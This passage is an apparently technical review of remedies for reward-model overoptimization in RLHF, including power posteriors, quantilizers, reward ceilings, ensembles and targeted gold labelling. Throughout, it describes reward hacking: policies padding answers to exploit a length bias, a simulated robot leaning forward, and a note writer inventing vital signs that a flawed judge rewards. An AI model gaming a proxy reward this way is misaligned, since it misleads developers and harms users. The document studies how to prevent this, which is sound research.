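Noiseless labels don't show how much better an answer is, since the better answer always wins. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that because comparisons don't record this margin, the error r − g can grow without limit even when the Bradley–Terry loss is perfectly minimized. Noiseless labels are an extreme case, because once a proxy ranks every pair correctly, doubling all its scores always lowers the loss further. But doubling changes only the scale of the rewards, which doesn't affect best-of-n and has the same effect on the tilted policy as raising λ.

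The remaining likely source of misspecification was that the proxies were much smaller than the gold model. The results therefore show that scarce data limit the peak when the judge is consistent, but they don't show whether human judges would produce a plateau. One could test this by repeating the experiment with a known length bonus added to the gold model's labels, or with labels pooled from two gold models that disagree.

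Other features of the study limit what one can conclude. The theory assumes normally distributed gold rewards, but in four prompts that the researchers examined, the distributions had longer tails on the low side. The researchers increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the experiment measured the benefit of covering more topics rather than judging the same answers more often. They fitted only the height of the peak, so the formula doesn't predict how far gold reward falls afterwards.

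### Fifteen million human votes

For human preferences, the largest relevant experiment measured the reward model's errors instead of the peak. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, using users' votes as the preferences. It measured the models' loss on other datasets during training.

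On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent text that contained an error or didn't address the question, the loss fell steadily as the data grew. The larger models also kept improving on many tests with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding. These errors seem to result from scarce data. A policy can exploit a reward model that scores fluent but wrong answers too highly, and more votes made such scoring less likely.

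On tests of subjective preference, the loss showed no such trend. The researchers suggest that the reward models became more neutral about style as training went on, while the people and AI models who labelled some of these tests preferred longer or richer answers. More StackExchange votes can't teach a reward model what a different group of judges likes, so we would expect the loss to level off if the votes and the tests have different pseudo-true rewards. The levelling off doesn't show which group's preferences are closer to the gold reward, and the judges who favor longer answers may be wrong.

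## Does a power posterior help?

If more comparisons can't correct a wrong likelihood, an analyst can give the likelihood less weight. Raising it to a power ζ between 0 and 1 before multiplying by the prior gives a **power posterior**, which is the ordinary posterior at ζ = 1 and the prior at ζ = 0. The tilted policy has the form of a posterior with exp(λ · r) as the likelihood, so a developer could also raise exp(λ · r) to the power ζ.

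### Data that are only roughly right

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, arrive at a power posterior indirectly. Ordinary inference conditions on the model having produced exactly the observed data. If small faults have distorted the data, the model did not produce exactly what was observed, so Miller and Dunson condition on the model having produced data close to the observed data. They call the result a **coarsened posterior**.

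Their example tests whether a coin is fair. The alternative is a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. The analysts think faults could shift the recorded share of heads by about ε = 0.02. Near one half, such a shift corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2ε², or 0.0008. They don't know the shift's exact size, so they give the tolerance R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α = 0.0008, which makes α = 1250.

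The chance that R exceeds a divergence D is exp(−α · D). Each possible coin θ therefore gets the weight

prior(θ) · E_θ[ exp( −α · D ) ],

where D is the divergence between the recorded share of heads, x̄, and the share X̄ in n undistorted tosses of that coin. For shares near one half, D is about 2(x̄ − X̄)², so exp(−α · D) has the shape of a normal curve with variance 1/(4α). X̄ itself varies around θ with variance 1/(4n). Averaging the curve over that variation adds the two variances, which gives ¼ · (1/n + 1/α). An ordinary likelihood from m tosses has variance 1/(4m), so the coarsened posterior treats n tosses as if there were only

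m = 1/(1/n + 1/α).

This amounts to raising the likelihood to the power m/n = 1/(1 + n/α). In the coin example, the approximation and the exact answer look identical when plotted. Miller and Dunson describe the derivation as heuristic for data with infinitely many possible values.

Now suppose the coin is fair, but faults raise the recorded share of heads to 51%. The formulas give these probabilities that the coin is fair:

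| Tosses | Effective tosses | Ordinary posterior | Coarsened posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 556 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 1,111 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 50,000 | 1,220 | 0.008 | 0.96 |
| No limit | 1,250 | 0 | 0.96 |

If 51% of the recorded tosses are heads, the ordinary posterior probability of a fair coin approaches zero as tosses accumulate. The coarsened posterior gives the data the weight of at most 1,250 tosses, which is too few to distinguish 51% from 50%. It is still sensitive to larger departures. If 56% of the recorded tosses are heads, its probability for the fair coin falls to 0.003.

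The method's main disadvantage, according to Miller and Dunson, is that the coarsened posterior stays uncertain even when the data are perfect. If a coin really lands heads 53% of the time and every toss is recorded correctly, the coarsened posterior still assigns a 75% probability to the coin being fair after unlimited tosses. When the chance of heads is estimated from a million clean tosses, the coarsened posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.014, compared with 0.0005 for the standard posterior.

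Coarsening also doesn't correct the direction of an error. When the recorder wrote down a third of the tails as heads, the share of heads was off by 1/6, and setting the tolerance to match gives α = 18. With unlimited tosses, the coarsened posterior gives 69% to the 60% coin and 30% to the fair one. It still favors the wrong coin, but at odds of about 2 to 1 instead of millions to one.

### Tempering a policy only rescales the pressure

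Raising the likelihood in the tilted policy to the power ζ gives

π0(y) · [ exp(λ · r(y)) ]^ζ = π0(y) · exp( ζλ · r(y) ),

which is the tilted policy at pressure ζλ. As λ runs over all positive numbers, so does ζλ. The tempered policies are therefore the same set of policies as before, and the highest gold reward among them is the same too. Tempering can stop a policy before its gold reward falls, but it can't raise the peak.

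The coarsened posterior's power changes with the amount of data. Since n independent acceptances correspond to λ = n, we can put λ in place of n, and the pressure becomes

λ / (1 + λ/α) = 1 / (β + 1/α).

Coarsening therefore adds 1/α to the coefficient of the KL penalty. This inference from the two formulas needs only algebra, but it is not a published theorem. It fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affected gold reward in the same way as early stopping.

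In the egg example, gold reward peaks at λ of about 2.9. Coarsening with α = 3 has this effect:

| λ | Gold reward | Pressure after coarsening | Gold reward after coarsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| 20 | −0.03 | 2.61 | 0.77 |
| No limit | −0.20 | 3.00 | 0.77 |

The fall in gold reward disappears, but only because α = 3 happens to match the peak. With α = 20, gold reward would still end at −0.03. With α = 0.5, it would never get above 0.55, and even with a perfect proxy it would reach only 0.57 instead of 1.

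The coin's analysts knew roughly how much the recording could be off. A developer's nearest equivalent is a limit, ε, on how much the proxy's error can differ between two answers. The errors then change the odds between any two answers by a factor of at most e^(λε), so setting λ = 1/ε keeps that factor to at most e. In the egg example, the errors differ by up to 1.5 points, so this rule gives λ = 0.67, where gold reward is 0.59, well short of the peak.

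The power posterior also has an advantage in statistics that doesn't carry over to policies. With 50,000 tosses, the coarsened posterior gives the data the weight of 1,220 tosses but still uses the proportion of heads among all 50,000, which is much less noisy than the proportion among 1,220. A reward model gives each answer one fixed score, so there is no noise to average out.

### Two ways off the curve

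The proof assumes one power for every prompt and leaves the base policy alone. Dropping either assumption can raise the peak.

Suppose half of a chatbot's prompts are the egg question and half are Gans's three-response example, whose gold reward peaks at a λ of about 29. The best single λ is about 3 and gives an average gold reward of 0.77. Using the best λ for each prompt raises the average to 0.82. A developer could get the same gain by setting a separate KL penalty for each prompt, but would have to know where each prompt's peak is.

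Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, raise the base policy to a power as well, so the target is proportional to π0(y)^a · exp(λ · r(y)). Setting a = 2 gives common answers more weight relative to rare ones, regardless of reward. In the egg example, this raises the peak from 0.77 to 0.96 because the padded answer is rare. It would do harm on a prompt where the best answer is rare. Their method therefore sets a and λ by gradient ascent on the gold rewards of sampled answers to a small set of prompts.

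### How statisticians choose the power

If nobody can set a tolerance in advance, the power has to be chosen from the data. SafeBayes, which Grünwald proposed in 2012 and Grünwald and van Ommen tested in their regression experiment, tries a list of powers such as 1, 1/2 and 1/4. For each power, it goes through the data in order. At each new data point, it forms the power posterior from the earlier points and calculates the log loss of predicting the new point with a single hypothesis drawn from that posterior, averaged over draws. It adds up these losses and picks the power with the smallest total.

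The usual Bayesian method would average the hypotheses' predictions and then take the log loss of the average. Suppose the posterior is split 50:50 between the two coins that land heads 20% and 80% of the time. The averaged prediction gives heads a probability of one half, for a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Drawing one of the coins and predicting with it has an average loss of 0.92. The gap is large when the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree, and zero when they agree.

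In the regression experiment, the posterior predicted well only by mixing bad hypotheses, so choosing the power by how well the averaged prediction did gave a value close to 1 and did not help. SafeBayes, which penalizes that mixing, chose a power of about 0.4 in one version with 100 data points and predicted very well. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did only slightly worse than the ordinary posterior.

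That success doesn't carry over to policies. In the regression example, the closest distribution in the model was a good one, but the ordinary posterior failed to reach it. A tilted policy does reach its target as λ grows, so the problem is the target itself. More generally, Miller's concentration theorem implies that a power posterior with fixed ζ concentrates in the same place as the ordinary posterior, only more slowly, because multiplying f_n by ζ doesn't move its minimum.

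Other ways of choosing the power can behave erratically. In *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) simulated regressions in which the model left out an important input. As the sample size n grew, SafeBayes settled near a constant power. Bayesian cross-validation gave powers that shrank roughly like 1/n, as the coarsened posterior's power does. Tuning on a held-out test set gave an effectively infinite power about half the time, so it ignored the prior in those cases. On wage data for 28,155 workers, SafeBayes nearly always gave a power close to 1, even when the researchers removed relevant variables.

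McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that once there is enough data for the posterior to concentrate, every power within a fixed range gives nearly the same predictions, whether or not the model is correct. There is then no well-defined best power. They did find differences in small samples, including some with 100 coin tosses. Their theorem doesn't cover the coarsened posterior, because it never concentrates.

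A fixed power is just as weak against heavy optimization. A power of one half reduces λ from 200 to 100, where the egg chatbot still pads almost every answer.

### Why the policy version needs gold labels

SafeBayes works because it tests the posterior formed from earlier data on each new data point. In the policy, the data are imaginary acceptances, and the proxy determines their probabilities.

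Given these acceptances, SafeBayes would always choose ζ = 1, the largest power on its list, however bad the proxy. After i − 1 acceptances at power ζ, the policy has pressure ζ · (i − 1). If the highest proxy reward is zero, the average log loss on the next acceptance is minus the policy's mean proxy reward. Mean proxy reward never falls as pressure rises, so every loss in the sum is smallest at the largest power.

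Watching for the proxy reward to level off doesn't help either. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that quality may start to fall before the proxy stops improving, and argues that a stopping rule needs a protected source of evidence about quality.

### HedgeTune

Khalaf and colleagues' method, HedgeTune, uses gold scores directly to tune the strength of three ways of selecting answers without changing the model's weights, including best-of-n and soft best-of-n. **Soft best-of-n** draws n answers and returns one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · r). At λ = 0 it samples from the base policy, and at very high λ it becomes best-of-n. Verdun and colleagues proved in 2025 that, for a fixed λ, soft best-of-n approaches the tilted policy as n grows, with a KL divergence that shrinks like 1/n.

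The third is **best-of-Poisson**, which Khalaf and colleagues introduced. It draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of others (with mean μ) and returns the highest-scoring answer. If proxy rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, its K is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the tilted policy with the same mean proxy reward. Real scores aren't uniform, so the researchers first convert them to percentiles. Best-of-Poisson therefore nearly matches a policy tilted on percentiles, which can differ from one tilted on the raw scores.

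HedgeTune takes a set of answers that have both proxy and gold scores, and converts each proxy score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. It then looks for the setting at which the derivative of mean gold reward is zero. For best-of-n, the condition is

E[ g(u) · (1/n + ln u) ] = 0,

where the average is over the answers that best-of-n returns. A standard root-finding method solves this for n as if n could be any positive number, and HedgeTune rounds the result. For soft best-of-n, the condition is that the covariance between gold reward and percentile within a pool of n answers averages zero.

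In a toy test, gold reward was proportional to u¹² · (1 − u), where u is the proxy-reward percentile as a fraction, so it was highest at the 92nd percentile. With the best possible gold reward scaled to 1, a single draw scored 0.19, best-of-12 scored 0.68 and best-of-80 scored 0.32. HedgeTune found the peak exactly.

For a more realistic test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and reversed the proxy's ranking among the top-scoring ones. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a tuned λ had about 10% more expected reward than best-of-n from around n = 50. This gain is relative to best-of-n run past its peak, not best-of-n stopped at the right n.

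They also trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, with and without flipping 25% of the labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Overoptimization was more pronounced with flipped labels and with fewer comparisons. Where it occurred, tuned soft best-of-n reached the same maximum gold reward as the other two methods and then stayed almost level as n grew. For some proxies, gold reward fell from the start, so it was best not to optimize.

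These results fit the algebra, since tuning removed the fall and left the peak where it was. Changing the method can still raise the peak a little. In the egg example, best-of-n peaks at 0.71 and the tilted policy at 0.77, so soft best-of-n with many draws could gain most of that difference.

The main limitation is the supply of gold scores. The second experiment had about 10 million answers with both scores, which only an automated gold model could provide. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger reward model or an AI judge too expensive for everyday use, but the policy then inherits that model's errors.

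HedgeTune may also stop at the wrong place, because a zero derivative can mark a trough or the lower of two peaks. In some of the runs, gold reward fell or stayed flat and then rose again at large n. A developer with the same scores could avoid this mistake by plotting the whole curve.

### Tempering the posterior over rewards

A developer could instead temper the posterior over reward functions by raising the Bradley–Terry likelihood of the judges' comparisons to a power ζ. This changes how sure the developer is about the reward, not how strongly the policy optimizes it. When there are many comparisons, Ray and colleagues' results for ordinary statistical models suggest that a fixed ζ leaves the posterior mean almost unchanged and divides the variance by ζ.

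The effect on the policy depends on how the developer uses the variance. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, compare the options. Suppose the posterior for an answer's reward is normal with mean μ and variance σ². Most training uses μ alone. Averaging the imaginary judge's acceptance probability, exp(λ · r), over the possible rewards gives an effective reward of

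μ + λσ²/2,

which favors answers with uncertain rewards. Planning for an adversary who can make the reward lower, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence from the posterior, gives

μ − λσ²/2.

Suppose the padded answer's reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, because judges have seen few such answers, while the other two rewards are certain. At λ = 5, the choice makes a large difference:

| Use of uncertainty | Padded answer's effective reward | Gold reward | Effective reward at ζ = ½ | Gold reward at ζ = ½ |
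|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1.40 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| Average acceptance probabilities | 2.03 | −0.05 | 2.65 | −0.19 |
| Assume an adversary | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.99 |

Tempering has no effect in the first row and makes the second worse. Only the second row follows from Bayes' theorem and the imaginary judge, so a developer who tempered the comparisons and then updated correctly would get more padding.

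In the third row, tempering helps and the policy moves off the original curve, but most of the benefit comes from the pessimism. Tempering only changes the penalty from λσ²/2 to λσ²/(2ζ), and Hahami and colleagues already let the developer set the size of that penalty separately from β.

The penalty also has to be larger for the overrated answers than for the others. If thousands of judges who like long answers had compared padded answers with full ones, the two rewards would be equally certain. Tempering would then increase both variances by the same factor, so the penalties would be equal and wouldn't change which answer ranks higher.

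A strong prior can change this, because giving the comparisons less weight pulls the posterior mean toward the prior. Suppose the prior for the length bonus is centered on zero and carries as much information as 10 observations, while the comparisons carry as much as 400. At full weight, the estimated bonus is 0.195 points per 100 words, and the padded answer outscores the full one by 1.36 to 1.20. At a power of 1/20, the bonus falls to 0.133, and if the quality estimates don't change, the full answer leads by 1.13 to 0.87. A prior 20 times as strong would give the same bonus without tempering, and either way the developer has to know beforehand to distrust length.

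## Do coarser rewards, or averaging over rewards, help?

Raising exp(λ · r) to a power shrinks every difference in proxy reward by the same factor, so a power posterior stays on the original curve. To leave that curve, a developer has to change some differences more than others, and the simplest way is to ignore small differences.

### Treating close scores as equal

A developer can coarsen a policy directly by conditioning the base policy on the proxy reward being within some tolerance of its maximum. Answers within the tolerance keep the same odds relative to one another as under the base policy, and all other answers get probability zero.

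In the three-response example from Gans, the proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the third response is rare and bad. The result depends on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | Responses allowed | Mean gold reward | K (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 3 | 0.400 | 3.91 |
| From 0.02 to just under 0.16 | 1 and 3 | 0.880 | 0.67 |
| 0.16 or more | All | 0.743 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, Response 3 still has the highest score, but its lead no longer counts, so it stays nearly as rare as it was. The gold reward is therefore 0.880, compared with 0.862 for the best tilted policy. In the egg example, any tolerance from 0.2 up to 1.3 leaves nine full answers for every padded one and gives a gold reward of 0.88. The tilted policy peaks at 0.77 and best-of-n at 0.71.

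The method fails if the proxy scores a bad answer above all the others by more than the tolerance, because then only the bad answer remains. It also fails if the tolerance is wide enough to allow mediocre answers. A cautious choice of tolerance is ε, the most that the proxy's error can differ between two answers. The best answer is then always allowed, and no allowed answer is more than 2ε worse. But ε is 1.5 in the egg example, and a tolerance that wide allows every answer.

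### Why a fixed tolerance can do better than tilting

Suppose a developer draws an answer from the base policy and also draws a tolerance at random, from an exponential distribution with mean 1/λ. If the answer's score is within the tolerance of the top score, the developer keeps it, and otherwise draws both again. An answer y passes with probability

exp( −λ · [r(y*) − r(y)] ),

where y* is the top-scoring answer. Multiplying this by π0(y) gives the tilted policy, so the tilted policy is a weighted average of fixed-tolerance policies. In the three-response example at λ = 29, where gold reward peaks, about 94% of the weight is on the policy that allows responses 1 and 3. Another 3% is on the policy that allows only response 3, and 3% is on the base policy.

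For a single prompt, a tilted policy's expected gold reward is a weighted average of the expected gold rewards at different fixed tolerances, so the best fixed tolerance does at least as well as the best tilted policy. The same argument covers any method that multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that never falls as proxy reward rises, including best-of-n. This is an inference from the formulas, not a published theorem.

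The advantage may be small. The parabola that might explain Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve has its top 3.5 standard deviations above the mean proxy score. With that parabola, the tilted policy's gain peaks at about 6.1 nats. Keeping only answers that score at least 3.25 standard deviations above the mean gains 8% more than that peak, at 7.5 nats.

Gold reward is also more sensitive to the choice of a fixed tolerance than to the choice of λ. In the three-response example, narrowing the tolerance from 0.02 to 0.019 cuts gold reward from 0.88 to 0.40, whereas the tilted policy's gold reward declines gradually as λ grows. Widening the tolerance helps as long as the newly allowed answers are better than the average of those already allowed. A developer needs gold scores for answers near the top of the proxy's range to find where widening stops helping.

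Training a model toward such a target carries another risk, because the tolerance turns the proxy into a reward of 1 for allowed answers and 0 for the rest. Dymetman's five-output example showed that a network trained on a reward like that can put most of its probability on one allowed output. If that output were the padded answer, the tolerance would not have helped. Drawing answers from the base policy and discarding those outside the tolerance avoids this problem but requires more draws.

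### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a similar rule, the **quantilizer**, which fixes a fraction of the base policy instead of a range of scores. It ranks the answers by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction q of the base distribution. At q = 1 it is the base policy, and as q shrinks it approaches the top-scoring answer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as an error-tolerant alternative to maximizing a utility function that leaves out some of what the operators care about.

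A quantilizer makes no answer more than 1/q times as probable as before. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the guarantee that follows from this. Suppose the proxy never underrates an answer, and overrates the base policy's answers by k on average. The quantilizer's answers are then overrated by at most k/q on average, so

mean gold reward ≥ mean proxy reward − k/q.

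In the egg example, the proxy overrates answers by 0.22 on average. The guarantee compares with the actual gold reward as follows:

| q | Mean proxy reward | Bound on overrating, k/q | Guaranteed gold reward | Actual gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 1.40 | 4.40 | −3.00 | −0.20 |

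The guarantee is highest at q = 0.5, where it is slightly above the best gold reward that any tilted policy achieves. A developer could find this q from k and the proxy's scores alone, and could estimate k by collecting gold scores for ordinary answers. This estimate may be unreliable because rare answers can contribute much of k. Padded answers account for over a third of k here, but a sample of 20 answers has a 36% chance of containing none.

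Under these assumptions, no policy has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. An adversary who could choose the errors, constrained only by their average under the base policy, would do the most damage by putting all the error on the answer whose probability had risen by the largest factor. A quantilizer limits that factor directly. With q = 0.5 it doubles the probability of the padded answer, while the tilted policy at its peak more than triples it.

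Carey also shows that if the proxy can overrate or underrate answers by any amount, only imitating the base policy has a guarantee. If it can underrate them by any amount but overrate them only by a limited amount, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, and a quantilizer in between does worse.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) uses a threshold on the score itself, which is closer to a tolerance. Its agent visits every state, then stays in a random state among those whose observed reward is above the threshold. The best threshold is 1 minus the square root of the fraction of states with corrupted rewards, or 0.9 if 1% are corrupted. The agent's average loss approaches zero as that fraction does.

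Carey tested quantilizers on three control tasks with deliberately misleading proxies. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned its proxy reward by leaning forward, when the real goal was to move. The quantilizers imitated the highest-scoring human demonstrations. On all three tasks, they beat agents trained to maximize the proxy. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than imitating every demonstration on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than that baseline on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task in which the guarantee applied. These experiments test the idea against a wrong reward, but they used small networks that only approximated the quantilizer, not language models.

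### Rewards with a ceiling

A ceiling is another way to make high scores equal. If a developer replaces r with min(r, c), all answers scoring above c tie, and optimization pressure doesn't change the odds between them. At high pressure, a ceiling has the same effect as a tolerance. With a ceiling of 1.2 in the egg example, gold reward rises with λ toward 0.88 and never falls.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested hard ceilings and several smoother alternatives. Lower ceilings reduced reward hacking, and so did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. Their preferred method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses

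σ( r − r_ref ),

where r_ref is the score of a reference answer from the model before reinforcement learning. This is the Bradley–Terry probability of preferring the new answer to the reference. It rises steeply at first and then levels off below 1.

In the main experiment, they trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the answers with those from the starting model. After one pass through the data, the results on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for length, were:

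| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw proxy reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled to between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The starting model's answers averaged 899 in length. Clipping probably failed because its ceiling depends on the running mean, which rises as the policy produces higher-scoring answers.

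The most informative comparison is with rescaling, which did nearly as well as PAR even though, at any moment, it only shifts the rewards and divides them by a constant. This is equivalent to lowering λ, so most of the benefit seems to come from weaker optimization, which a stronger KL penalty would also provide.

The egg example gives a similar result. If we average PAR over reference answers from the base policy, the gap between the padded and full answers shrinks from 0.2 to 0.043, and gold reward doesn't fall back to its starting value until λ reaches about 48, instead of 10. But the gap between the full and terse answers shrinks almost as much, so the peak rises only from 0.772 to 0.777. Fu and colleagues similarly report that, in practice, PAR had a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run and mainly helped by lengthening the period in which stopping was safe.

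Like Wang and colleagues' log-probability reward, PAR preserves the reward model's ranking of answers, so it can't change which answers the policy ends up favoring. A hard ceiling on the reward can change that, but someone has to choose its height. Training with PAR requires no gold scores, though a developer needs some to check the result.

The experiments don't isolate misspecification either. PAR helped less with GRPO, which has no critic (a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward). Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view that bounded rewards help partly by stabilizing the critic. Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the four models they trained on a second dataset, also didn't collapse when trained on the raw proxy. A test of coarsening would need to use a proxy with a known bias and compare the peaks as well as the final checkpoints.

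### Averaging over several reward models

The remedies so far keep the proxy's ranking of answers. A developer can also change the ranking by training several reward models, called an **ensemble**, and combining their scores. The ensemble is a rough sample from the posterior over rewards.

Hahami and colleagues describe the early experiments with ensembles. In 2024, Coste and colleagues compared combining an ensemble's scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The last two, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year for best-of-n and PPO, but found that an ensemble's members can share errors.

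All three rules follow from an adversary that can reweight the ensemble to lower an answer's reward, with a penalty of β per nat of KL divergence from the original weights. The effective reward is −β · ln E[exp(−r/β)], averaged over the ensemble, and it approaches the mean as β grows and the lowest score as β shrinks. Subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean is exact for normally distributed scores, but it can be very inaccurate in a small ensemble. Suppose eight of ten models score the padded answer 1.6 and two score it 0.6. At λ = 1/β = 20, the exact formula gives 0.68, while the variance formula gives −0.2, which is lower than any of the ten scores.

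Monteiro Paes and colleagues study a proxy that averages n bounded reward models, trained independently in the same way. They compare it with r̄, the average score over every model that this training could produce. They prove that as n grows, the gold reward of the tilted policy for the ensemble approaches that of the tilted policy for r̄, and the expected difference shrinks like 1/√n. If r̄ equals the gold reward, the ensemble's performance therefore approaches that of training on the gold reward itself. Otherwise, the ensemble's policy converges to the one tilted toward r̄, which is the wrong target.

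The proof first shows that switching from proxy r to proxy s changes the gold reward by at most the product of a constant, the standard deviation of gold reward, and the root-mean-square difference between r and s under the base policy. Averaging n independent errors divides the last factor by √n. But the constant can be as large as λ · exp(2λ · max|r|), which is about 6 million for the egg example at λ = 5. If each model's independent errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the bound would become useful only with more than a trillion models in the ensemble. Real ensembles probably converge much faster, but the theorem doesn't show how fast, and the paper includes no experiments on ensembles.

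The theorem explains why ensembles can't remove the errors that a wrong likelihood causes. All the members fit the same judges' choices with the same Bradley–Terry model, so with enough comparisons they approach the same pseudo-true reward. Averaging removes their independent errors, which come from limited data and random differences in training. But if every member has learned a length bonus of 0.2 points per 100 words, the average has the same bonus, no matter how many members the ensemble has.

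An ensemble can reduce bias if its members are wrong in different ways. Suppose half the models add 0.2 points per 100 words and the other half subtract 0.1. Their mean adds 0.05, so the full answer scores 1.05 and the padded one 0.2. Changing only the random seed isn't enough to make the errors differ this way, so the models need different judges, data or designs.

Fu and colleagues' comparison includes one method of this family, WARM, which averages the weights of five reward models trained with different seeds and learning rates. Its win rate was 60.7%, compared with 0.1% for a single reward model, and its answers had an average length of only 1,073. Much of what the policy exploited in that experiment may therefore have been specific to one reward model. But averaging weights isn't quite the same as averaging scores, and it may also have weakened the optimization by reducing the spread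 of the scores.

### Uncertainty disappears but bias remains

Instead of training an ensemble, a developer can approximate the posterior for one reward model. A **Laplace approximation** treats the posterior over the weights as a normal distribution centered on the trained values, with a width set by the curvature of the loss. Answers unlike those in the comparisons then get uncertain rewards. Researchers have applied this to the small set of extra weights used in a common fine-tuning method, and using the uncertainty estimates reduced overoptimization in best-of-n. Hahami and colleagues favor newer models that have a posterior over only the last layer, because a single run of the network then gives the mean and variance of an answer's reward.

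These methods show where comparisons are scarce, not where the likelihood is wrong. For a Bradley–Terry model, the curvature of the log-likelihood depends on which answers the judges compared and on the fitted probabilities, not on whether the judges chose for good reasons.

A calculation for the egg example shows the consequence. Suppose judges with a length bias compare pairs of equally good answers that differ by 100 words, and the reward model learns the bonus of 0.2 from their choices. Suppose also that it already knows the quality of each answer, and that the developer subtracts λσ²/2 from each reward. At λ = 5:

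| Comparisons | Standard deviation of the bonus | Padded answer's effective reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.064 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 1.34 | 0.78 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.40 | 0.72 |

The penalty works well with 1,000 comparisons because they leave the size of the judges' preference for length uncertain. More comparisons from the same judges remove that uncertainty, so the penalty stops protecting against the length bias. Penalizing uncertain rewards changes the curve and needs no gold scores, but when all the judges share a bias, it works only while data are scarce.

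Disagreement between judges is a different signal, and it doesn't shrink as data accumulate. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces the weight of a reward when an ensemble of value estimates or a group of annotators disagrees about it. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated control tasks, with three simulated annotators. It might also help the college-admissions chatbot, whose users disagree about the Pell Grant. But the method assumes that the expected size of the proxy's error is bounded by an increasing function of measured uncertainty. If every judge mistakes length for thoroughness, the proxy is wrong but the judges don't disagree, so the assumption fails.

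### Choosing which answers to label

To correct a bias that the judges share, a developer needs information from another source, such as expert reviews. Experts are expensive, so it matters which answers they review. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, propose choosing these answers before the final optimization begins. The developer collects gold scores for n answers, uses the scores to correct the proxy, then trains on the corrected proxy.

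Their theorem limits how far the resulting tilted policy falls short of the best possible value of the KL-regularized gold objective. If r is now the corrected proxy, the shortfall is at most

(λ/2) · C · Var(g − r),

where the variance is over the distribution from which the developer draws answers to label. C is the **coverage factor**. It is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under any policy on the path from the corrected proxy's policy to the ideal one, and its probability of being drawn for labelling. If optimization could make an answer common but the developer almost never labels it, C is enormous.

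The developer can't calculate C without knowing the gold reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues therefore assume that both the gold reward and the corrected proxy lie within a certain distance of the original proxy. For each answer, they take the highest probability it could have under any reward within that distance, then divide these probabilities by their total. This gives the **envelope distribution**, which has the smallest worst-case coverage factor.

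A developer can sample from the envelope by drawing answers from a policy optimized against the original proxy and rejecting some of the more common ones. In the egg example at λ = 5, suppose the developer assumes only that errors differ by at most 1.5 points between answers. The envelope then consists of 30% terse, 35% full and 35% padded answers. If the developer labels eight answers from the envelope, there is a 97% chance that at least one is padded, compared with 34% for eight answers from the base policy.

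Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a judge with an obvious flaw. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model, the judge, scored the notes for completeness. Its scoring instructions rewarded recording vital signs, so it overrated notes that included invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes and had a third model use those labels to rewrite the instructions. They then trained the note writer with DPO. They used GPT-5.6 Terra instead of physicians as the gold standard.

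| Note writer | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Trained after labelling notes from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The eight well-chosen labels prevented the harm, although they hardly improved the notes beyond their starting quality.

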